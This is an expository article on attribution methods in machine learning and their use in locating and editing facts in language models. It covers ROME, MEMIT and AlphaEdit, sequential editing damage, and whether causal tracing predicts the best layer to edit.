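# Using attribution methods to edit, steer and audit AI systems

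## What attribution measures and what it is used for

An attribution method takes one output of an AI system and divides the credit for it among the things that went into producing it. If a bank's model turns down a loan application, the method might assign most of the credit for the refusal to the applicant's debts and a little to her short time in her job. Engineers want these scores to find which part of a faulty model to repair, and lenders want them because they may have to give customers reasons when they refuse a loan.

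Attribution methods differ in what they score. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds. Feature attribution scores the data the model receives, such as an income, a pixel or a word in a prompt. Component attribution scores the model's internal parts, from single neurons up to whole layers. Data attribution scores the training examples from which the model learned. Separate research communities developed the three kinds and described them in different terms, but all three use the same techniques, which are to remove something and observe the output, take a gradient, or fit a simple linear model to the results of many removals. For training examples, the simplest method is leave-one-out, which means deleting one example, retraining the model and comparing the results. This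 requires a full training run per example, so researchers mostly use approximations such as influence functions, which estimate the effect without retraining.

In work on language models, "attribution" can also mean finding a document that supports an answer. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls this corroborative attribution, and uses "contributive attribution" for finding the training sources that influenced the answer. A document may support an answer without having influenced it. The scores below are all contributive.

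### Tokens, activations and weights

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then an MLP processes each token separately. The heads and the MLP add their results to the vectors they receive. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this running sum makes it possible to divide the final prediction into contributions from individual parts of the model. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

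An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. It changes with every prompt, whereas the weights, which are the numbers learned in training, stay the same until someone alters them.

### The formulas

Here, $f(x)$ is the output being explained, such as the score of the word "Paris", and $x_1, \dots, x_d$ are the input features or activations that receive credit. Every method also needs a baseline $x'$, a reference value that represents the absence of the thing receiving credit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) compares this to the way people assign blame, which involves imagining how things would have gone without whatever they hold responsible.

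Ablation carries out that thought directly. It replaces one value by its baseline and records the loss:

$$A_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i)$$

The baseline for an activation is usually zero or the activation's average over a dataset. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the average as slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a network.

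Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with an activation from another run of the same model. In the example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" in the first run and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" in the second. A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carried enough of the difference between the two prompts to change the answer.

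The second prompt therefore decides what the experiment can find. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre picks out the parts that deal with the landmark, while swapping the English sentence for its Italian translation picks out the parts that store the language. The direction of copying matters too. Denoising copies activations from a clean run, which gives the right answer, into a corrupted run, and tests whether a part is sufficient to bring the answer back. Noising goes the other way and tests whether the part is necessary. (Causal tracing is a denoising variant that corrupts the prompt with random noise.)

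Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between noising and denoising with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Noising identifies both the head and the neuron. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because a clean copy of its activation already reflects the upstream computation. So a part that restores a behaviour may just be downstream of the parts that produced it.

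Ablation and patching need a separate run for every part. Gradient times input scores everything in a single backward pass, the calculation that training already uses:

$$G_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes with $x_i$ when the other inputs are held fixed. Multiplying it by $x_i$ gives a linear estimate of how much the output would fall if $x_i$ were set to zero, so the baseline is implicitly zero. For another baseline $x'_i$, the gradient is multiplied by $x_i - x'_i$ instead. The estimate fails where the function has flattened out. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the score is 0, even though $x$ is the only input and the output has risen by 1.

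Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient at every point on the straight line from baseline to input:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For an image, the baseline might be a black picture. The scores add up to exactly $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough in practice.

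Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where the problem is to share out a joint payoff. Start from the baseline, add the inputs one at a time, and note how much the output changes when input $i$ arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

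Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ inputs, $S$ is a set of inputs that arrived before $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are present. An exact calculation requires evaluating $2^d$ combinations, so the widely used tool SHAP estimates the values. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) and proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. The proof takes $v$ as given, but defining $v$ means deciding how to handle absent inputs. A model that expects an income cannot run without one, so someone has to choose a number to replace an absent income. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that this choice has consequences of its own.

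Integrated gradients also has a uniqueness result. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims, and that different sets of axioms were needed to single out the method. Even a sound uniqueness proof doesn't establish what the attribution scores are useful for.

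### Two inputs that do the same job

A small function shows how far attribution methods can differ. Let $f(a,b) = a + b - ab$, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0 for each. The output is 1 if either input is 1 and 0 if both are 0, as in a logical OR, so the inputs are redundant.

Ablating $a$ gives $f(0,1) = 1$, so the output doesn't change, and by symmetry the same holds for $b$. Restoring $a$ alone to the baseline raises the output from $f(0,0) = 0$ to its full value, $f(1,0) = 1$. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $1 - b$, which is 0 at $(1,1)$, so gradient times input gives 0. Along the straight line from baseline to input, both values equal $\alpha$, so the gradient is $1 - \alpha$ and its integral from 0 to 1 is 1/2. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. Adding $a$ first contributes 1 and adding it second contributes 0, so the average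 is 1/2.

| Method | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation from the full input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restoring one input to the baseline run | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. Ablation measures how much the output drops when one input is removed and the other is kept. Restoration measures the effect of one input on its own. The gradient measures the effect of a very small change to an input from its current value. The remaining two methods divide the total between the inputs.

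The halves add up to the output, but they don't show that the inputs are redundant. Integrated gradients and Shapley values also give 1/2 to each input for the average $(a+b)/2$ and the product $ab$, again with both inputs at 1. Removing one input halves the average, reduces the product to zero and leaves $a + b - ab$ unchanged, so someone who sees only "1/2 each" cannot tell which of the three cases holds.

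The two methods also sometimes disagree. One example is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers. With $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of 0, integrated gradients assigns all the credit to $x_1$, while a Shapley calculation splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

Redundancy occurs in real networks. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) first built a toy transformer in which either of two attention heads could produce the output. A gradient method run from the clean input found neither head. A search that removed connections one at a time kept only one, and the search order determined which. Denoising found both. They then tested GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards, on a task where it must work out who receives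 a drink from John. Cutting one connection of an "or" pair changed the output very little. This partly follows from their definition of such pairs as connections that denoising found and noising missed. The more informative finding is that the paired connections nearly always involved heads that did the same job and could replace each other.

Some of these stand-ins, such as the backup heads that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, take over only when a researcher ablates the head that normally does the work. The replacement is partial. In one study the backup made up for about 0.7 of the lost contribution, so an ablation would measure only the remaining 0.3. Removing one redundant part leaves the behaviour in place, and a score near zero does not show that the part was inactive.

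### Three uses of a score

People use attribution to choose what to change in a model, to predict what a change will do, and to justify a decision. A score that works for one of these purposes can fail at another.

An engineer choosing what to change needs a complete list of candidates more than exact numbers. To switch off $a + b - ab$, the engineer has to find both inputs, but ablating them one at a time finds neither. Rough scores are enough for a first pass, because ruling out a wrong candidate takes only one more experiment. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using gradients to draw up a shortlist and interventions such as patching to check it.

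Predicting the effect of a change requires scores that are accurate for that particular change. COAR, a method from Zhang, Han and colleagues, gives each internal part a score and estimates the effect of removing a group by adding its members' scores. Fitting a linear model of this kind to $a + b - ab$ over the four on-off combinations of its inputs gives each input a score of 1/2. These scores correctly predict that removing both inputs lowers the output by 1. They also predict that removing only one lowers it by 1/2, when doing so actually leaves the output unchanged. No linear scores can get both right, because the effect of removing $a$ depends on whether $b$ is still there.

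Justifying a decision is even harder. Suppose $f = 1$ stands for a refused loan, $a$ for high debts and $b$ for a recently missed payment, and either fact is enough for a refusal. Ablation gives neither fact any credit, because removing just one doesn't change the decision. This is correct but doesn't help the applicant. Splitting the credit equally suggests that clearing her debts would bring her halfway to a loan, when she would still be refused until both problems were gone. Telling her that either fact alone was enough for a refusal is closer to what she needs. That explanation comes from the restoration test, which most explanation tools do not report.

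The applicant also cannot check the explanation she is given, because she cannot rerun the bank's model. An engineer can make the change that an attribution suggests and see whether the model behaves differently. Sundararajan and colleagues, who list giving users a rationale among the purposes of attribution, say they turned to axioms because they found no experiment that could distinguish a misbehaving method from a misbehaving model. Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed, therefore matters most for recipients like the applicant, who are least able to test it.

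### Sparse autoencoders, steering and editing

When scoring a model's internal parts, the choice of which parts to score matters as much as the formula. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that approximates an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the activation has numbers. The SAE computes a strength for each direction, $z = \sigma(xW_{enc} + b_{enc})$, where $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, and rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = zW_{dec} + b_{dec}$. Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where the first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises using many directions at once. Each direction is called an SAE latent,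 and people can often name the concept it responds to. Researchers can ablate latents or take gradients through them like any other part, but the resulting scores apply to the rebuilt activation and may be inaccurate for the original model where the copy is poor.

Steering changes a model's behaviour as it runs, without changing its weights. It adds a direction $v$ to an activation, $\hat{x} = x + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common way to compute $v$ is to run the model on prompts that bring out a trait and on prompts that bring out its opposite, average the activations in each group, and subtract the second average from the first. Another is to use the directions of SAE latents that are more active in the first group. Steering takes little compute and stops as soon as the operator stops adding the vector. It relies on the concept having a direction that overlaps little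 with those of other concepts. Where directions overlap, steering changes other behaviours too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues cite recent evidence that some steering methods improve behaviour on the surface while making a model easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its safety training).

Model editing alters the weights, so the change lasts. In the survey's notation, the new weights are $\theta' = \theta + M \odot \Delta\theta$, where $\Delta\theta$ is the update and the mask $M$ confines it to selected places, such as one MLP layer. The editor picks the update that best achieves the new behaviour, such as a corrected fact, subject to a penalty for disturbing anything else. Researchers use attribution to choose the mask. They find which parts of the model produce the behaviour, a step called localisation, and allow changes only there. According to the survey, if the mask misses the mechanism,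 the edit may fail to fully achieve the new behaviour, move the old behaviour to other parts of the model or produce brittle side effects.

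## Locating and rewriting one fact in a language model

Most methods for rewriting a fact inside a language model build on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). ROME is now dated, since its test models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), are tiny by present standards and newer editors can handle far more facts. But many of these editors still follow its two steps, using attribution to choose which layers to edit and then an equation to calculate the new weights.

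### Tracing one prompt

GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Causal tracing uses three kinds of run to find the activations that carry this fact. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual while the experimenter stores every activation. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, which obscures which building the sentence is about and makes "Seattle" much less likely. The restoration run uses the same noise, but the experimenter resets one activation, at one token and one layer, to its clean value. The model then computes the rest of the run from this mix of clean and noisy activations.

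Write $P[o]$, $P_*[o]$ and $P_{*,h}[o]$ for the probability of the right answer $o$ in the clean run, the corrupted run and the run that restores activation $h$. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of $h$ are

$$TE = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad IE_h = P_{*,h}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Meng and colleagues averaged these over 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The noise cut the probability of the right word from 27% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Activations in the last layers at the last token of the prompt had strong effects, as expected, since the model produces its answer there. The new finding was a second peak in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring one activation there, at layer 15, brought back 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the drop.

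They then tried to separate the effect of the MLPs from that of attention. Restoring the output of a single MLP did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the MLPs then recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. They also tried restoring an activation while freezing the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, which suggests that the information has to pass through the middle MLPs to affect the answer.

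This localisation identifies only a range of layers, and it holds on average rather than for every prompt. For the prompt about where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not the last subject token, "Electric". Tracing is also a form of denoising, so it doesn't test whether a part is necessary. Still, its results were clearer than those of integrated gradients, whose scores on the same prompts were scattered across the network and highlighted neither the last subject token nor the middle MLPs.

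### An MLP layer as a store of keys and values

An MLP has two weight matrices with a non-linear function between them. The first matrix and the function turn the activation at a token into an intermediate vector $k$. The second matrix, $W$, turns $k$ into the layer's output, $v = Wk$. Zhang and colleagues describe the common interpretation of the MLP as a memory, in which the first half detects a pattern, such as the name of a building, and the second half outputs what the model has learned about it. This is why $k$ is called the "key" and $v$ the "value".

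One matrix can hold many pairs. Suppose the keys $k_1, \dots, k_n$ all have length 1 and stand at right angles to each other. Then $W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ returns exactly $v_j$ when it multiplies $k_j$, because every other term vanishes. Real keys overlap, so a real matrix can only compromise. Put the keys into the columns of a matrix $K$ and the values into the columns of $V$. The best compromise is the $W$ that minimises $\|WK - V\|^2$, the sum of all squared errors, and it satisfies

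$$WKK^\top = VK^\top$$

Meng and colleagues assume that training left $W$ at this optimum. Nobody trains a language model with this objective, so the assumption is a convenient idealisation, supported mainly by how well the resulting edits work.

### Solving for the new weights

Suppose the edit is to move the Space Needle to Paris. Let $k_*$ be the key for "Space Needle" and $v_*$ a value that makes the model answer "Paris". ROME looks for a matrix $\hat{W}$ that fits the old pairs as closely as possible and returns the new value exactly, $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. With a vector of multipliers $\Lambda$ for the constraint, the Lagrangian is

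$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^\top(\hat{W}k_* - v_*)$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $\hat{W}$ to zero gives $\hat{W}KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$. Subtracting the equation for the old weights leaves $(\hat{W} - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, where $C = KK^\top$. Since $C$ is symmetric, the solution is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

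Substituting $\hat{W}$ into the constraint gives the expression for $\Lambda$. The change to the weights is a single column times a single row, so it is a matrix of rank one, which gave the method its name. $C$ measures how the old keys overlap. Computing it exactly would require every key the model has learned, so ROME estimates it from a sample of Wikipedia text.

The formula also gives the effect on every other key $k$:

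$$\hat{W}k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The Space Needle's own key receives the full change. A subject with a similar key also receives part of the change, even when that subject should stay the same. A prompt that never produces a similar key is almost unaffected.

ROME still has to find $k_*$ and $v_*$. For the key, it has the model generate 50 random texts of 2 to 10 tokens, puts the subject's name after each, and averages the intermediate vector at the last token of the name. For the value, it runs gradient descent on a vector $z$ that temporarily replaces the MLP's output at that token. The search raises the probability of "Paris" after the prompt, again with random texts in front. It also penalises any shift in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", to keep the edit from changing what kind of thing the model says the Space Needle is. The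 weights change only once, after this search, when both vectors go into the formula.

### Results on CounterFact

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. An edit succeeds if the model afterwards gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. CounterFact applies the same test to rephrased prompts. For neighbouring facts, the true answer should still have the higher probability. For example, an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris should leave other landmarks in Seattle. The table shows the percentage of tests passed over 7,500 single edits to GPT-2 XL.

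| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Plain fine-tuning inserted the fact but damaged neighbouring facts. With the cap, it left most of them intact, but the edit failed on half of the paraphrases. ROME did well on both paraphrases and neighbouring facts. The contrast with plain fine-tuning was sharper on GPT-J, where 78.9% of neighbouring facts were intact after ROME and 10.3% after plain fine-tuning. Knowledge Neurons, an earlier method that also relies on attribution, uses gradient-based scores to pick single neurons and then changes their weights, but it barely altered the answers. Since it differs from ROME in both where and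 how it edits, the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

The success score is lenient because it only requires the model to give the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The margin between the two is more informative. After a ROME edit, the false answer led by 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt but by only 62.7 on paraphrases, so the edit had a weaker effect when the wording changed. The edited model also generates other false claims that fit the new fact. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, for example, GPT-2 XL credited him with the first vaccine.

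The researchers repeated the edits at other layers and tokens. Edits to the middle layers at the last subject token worked best, and the researchers took this as confirmation of the tracing result. However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that tracing does not predict where an edit will succeed.

### From one fact to ten thousand

ROME edits one fact at a time, and repeating it wears the model out. On GPT-J it worked well for 10 edits in a row and was already degrading at 32. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, therefore developed MEMIT, which inserts a whole batch in one calculation. It stacks the new keys and values in matrices $K_1$ and $V_1$ and minimises the errors on old and new pairs together. The change to the weights is

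$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

$R$ is the error of the current weights on the new facts. $C_0$ is the average overlap of old keys in a text sample, multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000, that sets how strongly the edit protects old knowledge. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT optimize the same objective, except that ROME requires the new fact to be stored exactly and MEMIT allows a small error.

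MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, which does less harm than making one large change in a single layer. In GPT-J, it edits the MLPs in layers 3 to 8, which causal tracing pointed to. For each fact, MEMIT first finds the activation that layer 8 should produce. It then changes layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap between the current activation and that target, recomputes the activations, changes layer 4 to close a fifth of the remaining gap, and so on until the change to layer 8 closes the rest.

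After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT passed 98.9% of the tests on edited prompts, 88.6% on paraphrases and 73.7% on neighbouring facts, compared with 83.5% on neighbouring facts for the unedited model. ROME, applied 10,000 times in sequence, scored about 50% on all three types of test. Fine-tuning reached 99.4% on edited prompts, but the model could no longer write coherent text. With only a handful of edits, ROME was still slightly better than MEMIT on paraphrases.

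AlphaEdit is a successor that many recent studies use as a baseline. It allows only weight changes $\Delta$ for which $\Delta K_0 = 0$, where $K_0$ holds the keys of the knowledge to preserve. These changes form a null space, and they leave the output for every preserved key unchanged. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that this guarantee is only approximate in practice, because the editor estimates the null space from a limited sample of keys.

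### Reversed questions and implied facts

An edited model usually cannot recall its new fact in reverse, as a person could. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called BAKE to measure this. One of its edits changes the country whose capital is Paris to England, and the benchmark then tests whether the model names Paris when asked for England's capital. It includes only cases where the model could answer the reversed question correctly before the edit, so a failure can't be explained by the model not knowing the relation. After editing with AlphaEdit, LLaMA-3 8B recalled 98.45% of the edited facts in the original direction and 0.88% in reverse.

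The update formula explains much of this. The edit responds to the key for "Paris" as a subject, and a question about England's capital produces a different key. Xu and colleagues found that most editing methods hadn't even raised the probability of the desired reverse answer. Diffusion language models also fail on reversed questions, even though they can fill in masked words in any order. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) attributes this partly to the reverse question not activating a weight change fitted to one key. Its remedy is to install keys from both sides of the statement.

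Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trace the failure of edits to carry over to related facts to how a model encodes relations. They trained models on a dataset of relational knowledge until a bilinear structure emerged, in which roughly one matrix per relation links the vectors of the two things related. Edits carried over to the reverse fact and to facts that depended on it in models with this structure, but not in models without it. If this holds for ordinary language models, a better editing algorithm alone won't solve the problem.

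Edited models do little better on facts that the edit implies. If the Space Needle is in Paris, it is in France, and its visitors pay in euros. Researchers call the ability to answer questions about such implied facts portability. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a portability score of 7.08 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before editing and 14.60 after single edits with AlphaEdit, while the score for unrelated knowledge fell from 56.73 to 40.61. When AlphaEdit made its edits in sequence, on a dataset of events, portability was 14.22 and the score for unrelated knowledge was 19.96. Descriptions of events are harder to edit than a landmark's location, so these figures may understate how well an editor works on simple facts. Even so, the score for unrelated knowledge fell by much more than portability rose.

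The best reverse score that Xu and colleagues highlight, 51.78% on LLaMA-3 8B, came from a method that puts the new fact and some examples in the prompt instead of changing the weights. The edit lasts only while the fact stays in the prompt, where it takes up space and sometimes leads the model to give irrelevant answers. Xu and colleagues suggest combining prompts with weight edits.

### Damage from many edits in sequence

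MEMIT made its 10,000 edits in one batch. But facts change one after another, so an editor that keeps a model up to date has to change weights it has already altered. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested this with up to 2,000 successive MEMIT edits to GPT-J. Forgetting stayed gradual for much longer than with ROME, where a single bad edit could destabilise the model.

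AlphaEdit lasts longer still, but estimates of how long vary widely. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) confirmed the original finding of stable performance up to 3,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. Several general abilities declined steadily beyond roughly 5,000 to 7,000 edits, and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found that both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after 2,000 successive edits on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B was reduced to guessing on MMLU after 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit. The reproduction study also found large differences between models, so a limit measured on one model does not reliably predict the limit on another.

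Exam scores can miss some of the damage as well. The Qwen study also tested unedited facts, and how much the model relied on its own memory rather than a document in the prompt. Sequential editing disturbed that balance, and control experiments showed that a general loss of ability did not explain the change. This is a serious problem for any system that looks up documents before answering, and the usual check on neighbouring facts doesn't detect it.

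Liu and colleagues trace the collapse to the way the weights drift. Sequential MEMIT treats every edit as if it were the first, and the worst-case size of the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits. Methods that also protect the keys of earlier edits, as AlphaEdit does, slow this to logarithmic growth. Batch editing has a bound that stays constant, and in their experiments it remained effective at 10,000 edits. They therefore derived a sequential rule that reproduces the batch result after every step. With its terms collected, it reads

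$$W_{j+1} = W_j + \lambda_1\,(v_{j+1} - W_jk_{j+1})\,k_{j+1}^\top A_{j+1}^{-1}$$

Here $k_{j+1}$ and $v_{j+1}$ are the new key and value, and the bracket is the error that the current weights make on them. The matrix $A_{j+1}$ sums the overlaps of all keys so far, from both pre-training and edits, and the constant $\lambda_1$ sets the weight given to edits. The editor has to store only this matrix, not a list of past facts. In exact arithmetic the rule matches batch editing, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that rounding errors can accumulate. A bound on the weights also doesn't by itself prove that the model keeps its abilities. Because the rule solves the same equation for the same keys, it doesn't help with reversed questions.

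*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) recommends returning to fine-tuning, which ROME had seemed to make obsolete. It attributes the method's poor record to flawed implementations and proposes a corrected version, LocFT-BF, which trains only selected parts of the model. Its developers report that LocFT-BF clearly outperforms the leading editing methods and can handle 100,000 edits and models of up to 72 billion parameters. LocFT-BF still requires choosing which parts to train, but the developers chose them by comparing how well fine-tuning worked in different positions.

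## Whether the located place is the best place to edit

The case for editing the middle MLP layers rests on averages over many facts. On average, ROME's edits worked best in roughly the layers where tracing effects were largest. These averages can agree even when the trace of a single fact doesn't show where to edit it. Suppose every fact is easiest to edit at layer 6, and the average tracing effect also peaks there. An engineer who traces one fact, finds its peak at layer 18 and edits layer 18 will do worse than one who ignores the trace and edits layer 6.

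Hase, Bansal and colleagues' *Does Localization Inform Editing?* compares tracing and editing results for each of 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J completes correctly. For many of these facts, the tracing effect peaked in layers that ROME and MEMIT do not edit, such as layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet both methods can still rewrite such facts.

### Comparing traces and edits fact by fact

The comparison needs two numbers for each fact at each layer $\ell$. One is the tracing effect, here the share of the lost probability that comes back when the experimenter restores the clean MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers:

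$$T_\ell = \frac{P_{*,\ell}[o] - P_*[o]}{P[o] - P_*[o]}$$

As before, $P[o]$ and $P_*[o]$ are the probabilities of the right answer in the clean and corrupted runs, and $P_{*,\ell}[o]$ is its probability after the restoration. Each layer gets the score of whichever token has the largest effect. The other number is the rewrite score, which measures how far an edit at layer $\ell$ moves the model towards the new answer $o'$:

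$$S_\ell = \frac{P_\ell'[o'] - P[o']}{1 - P[o']}$$

$P_\ell'[o']$ is the probability of the new answer after the edit. The score is 0 if the edit changes nothing and 1 if the edited model is certain of the new answer.

At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with larger tracing effects tended to have slightly lower rewrite scores. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. If the located place were the best place to edit, the correlation should be positive.

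Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to the rewrite scores from nine layers. The layer ROME edited explained 94.7% of the variance on its own, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

The 94.7% probably reflects little more than ROME's failures at layer 28, the last layer tested. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer. Nearly all edits outside layer 28 succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Tracing also added little on a harder measure, the success of ROME's edits on paraphrased prompts. There, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. On an overall score that averages rewriting, paraphrases and neighbouring facts, larger tracing effects went with somewhat worse edits at most layers.

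The finding also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset that phrases facts as questions, and for traces taken only at the last subject token. Since tracing doesn't test whether a part is necessary, Hase and colleagues also set MLP outputs to zero in a clean run and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. These ablation scores didn't predict edit success either.

### Five versions of the editing problem

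Inserting a false fact means raising the probability of a false answer on a clean prompt, whereas tracing adds noise to the subject and measures increases in the probability of the true answer. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four further editing problems, some of them closer to tracing. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", which the model should complete with "Spain".

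They ran every version with four editors: ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes, applied to either one layer or five. The table shows how much of the variance in rewrite scores the choice of layer explains, as a range over the four editors, and the most that tracing adds to it.

| Version | Aim of the edit | Explained by layer | Most that tracing adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 67.7–94.7% | 0.2 points |
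| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gives for a noisy subject | 6.7–75.1% | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 64.3–92.5% | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 38.3–90.5% | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make it answer "Spain" although the subject is noisy | 34.5–69.7% | 3.2 points |

Tracing was almost no help for fact erasure. This is surprising, because removing a fact would seem to depend more on knowing its location than writing over it does. Editing five layers, to match the five that tracing restores, made no real difference.

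Tracing helped a little with fact forcing when the edits were made by fine-tuning. Fact forcing and fact amplification both raise the probability of the same target, so Hase and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from fact forcing's noisy input. The result has little practical use, because nobody needs a model that answers correctly when its input is scrambled. Even for fact forcing, always editing one early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose a layer for each fact.

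### Why edits work away from the located layers

One explanation is that tracing shows where information passes, which need not be where an editor should change the weights. A restored activation may bring back the answer only because it carries what earlier layers computed. The fact forcing result fits this explanation, because tracing and editing agreed more closely when the edit had to work under the same noise. But agreement rose by only 3.2 points, so most of the mismatch must have another cause.

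Another possibility is that the model stores each fact redundantly, or spreads it so widely that every layer holds a piece. Any layer would then be a reasonable place to edit. Hase and colleagues tested this on the 74 facts with the most concentrated traces, in which at most three layers besides the peak reached half of its height. If spreading were the problem, tracing should predict edit success well for these facts. But the choice of layer alone explained 92.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this by 0.2 percentage points. A complete second copy of a fact would also usually appear as a second peak, since denoising finds either of two redundant parts. The test is less able to rule out fragments that restore the answer only when combined, and 74 facts is a small sample.

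Hase and colleagues propose that an edit can override information stored elsewhere. All layers add their outputs to the same running sum, so a strong new value from one layer may outweigh what the others contribute. This would explain why ROME succeeds at almost every layer. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit this would be surprising. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, which suggests that later layers depend on information arriving at the right point. They left the hypothesis for others to test.

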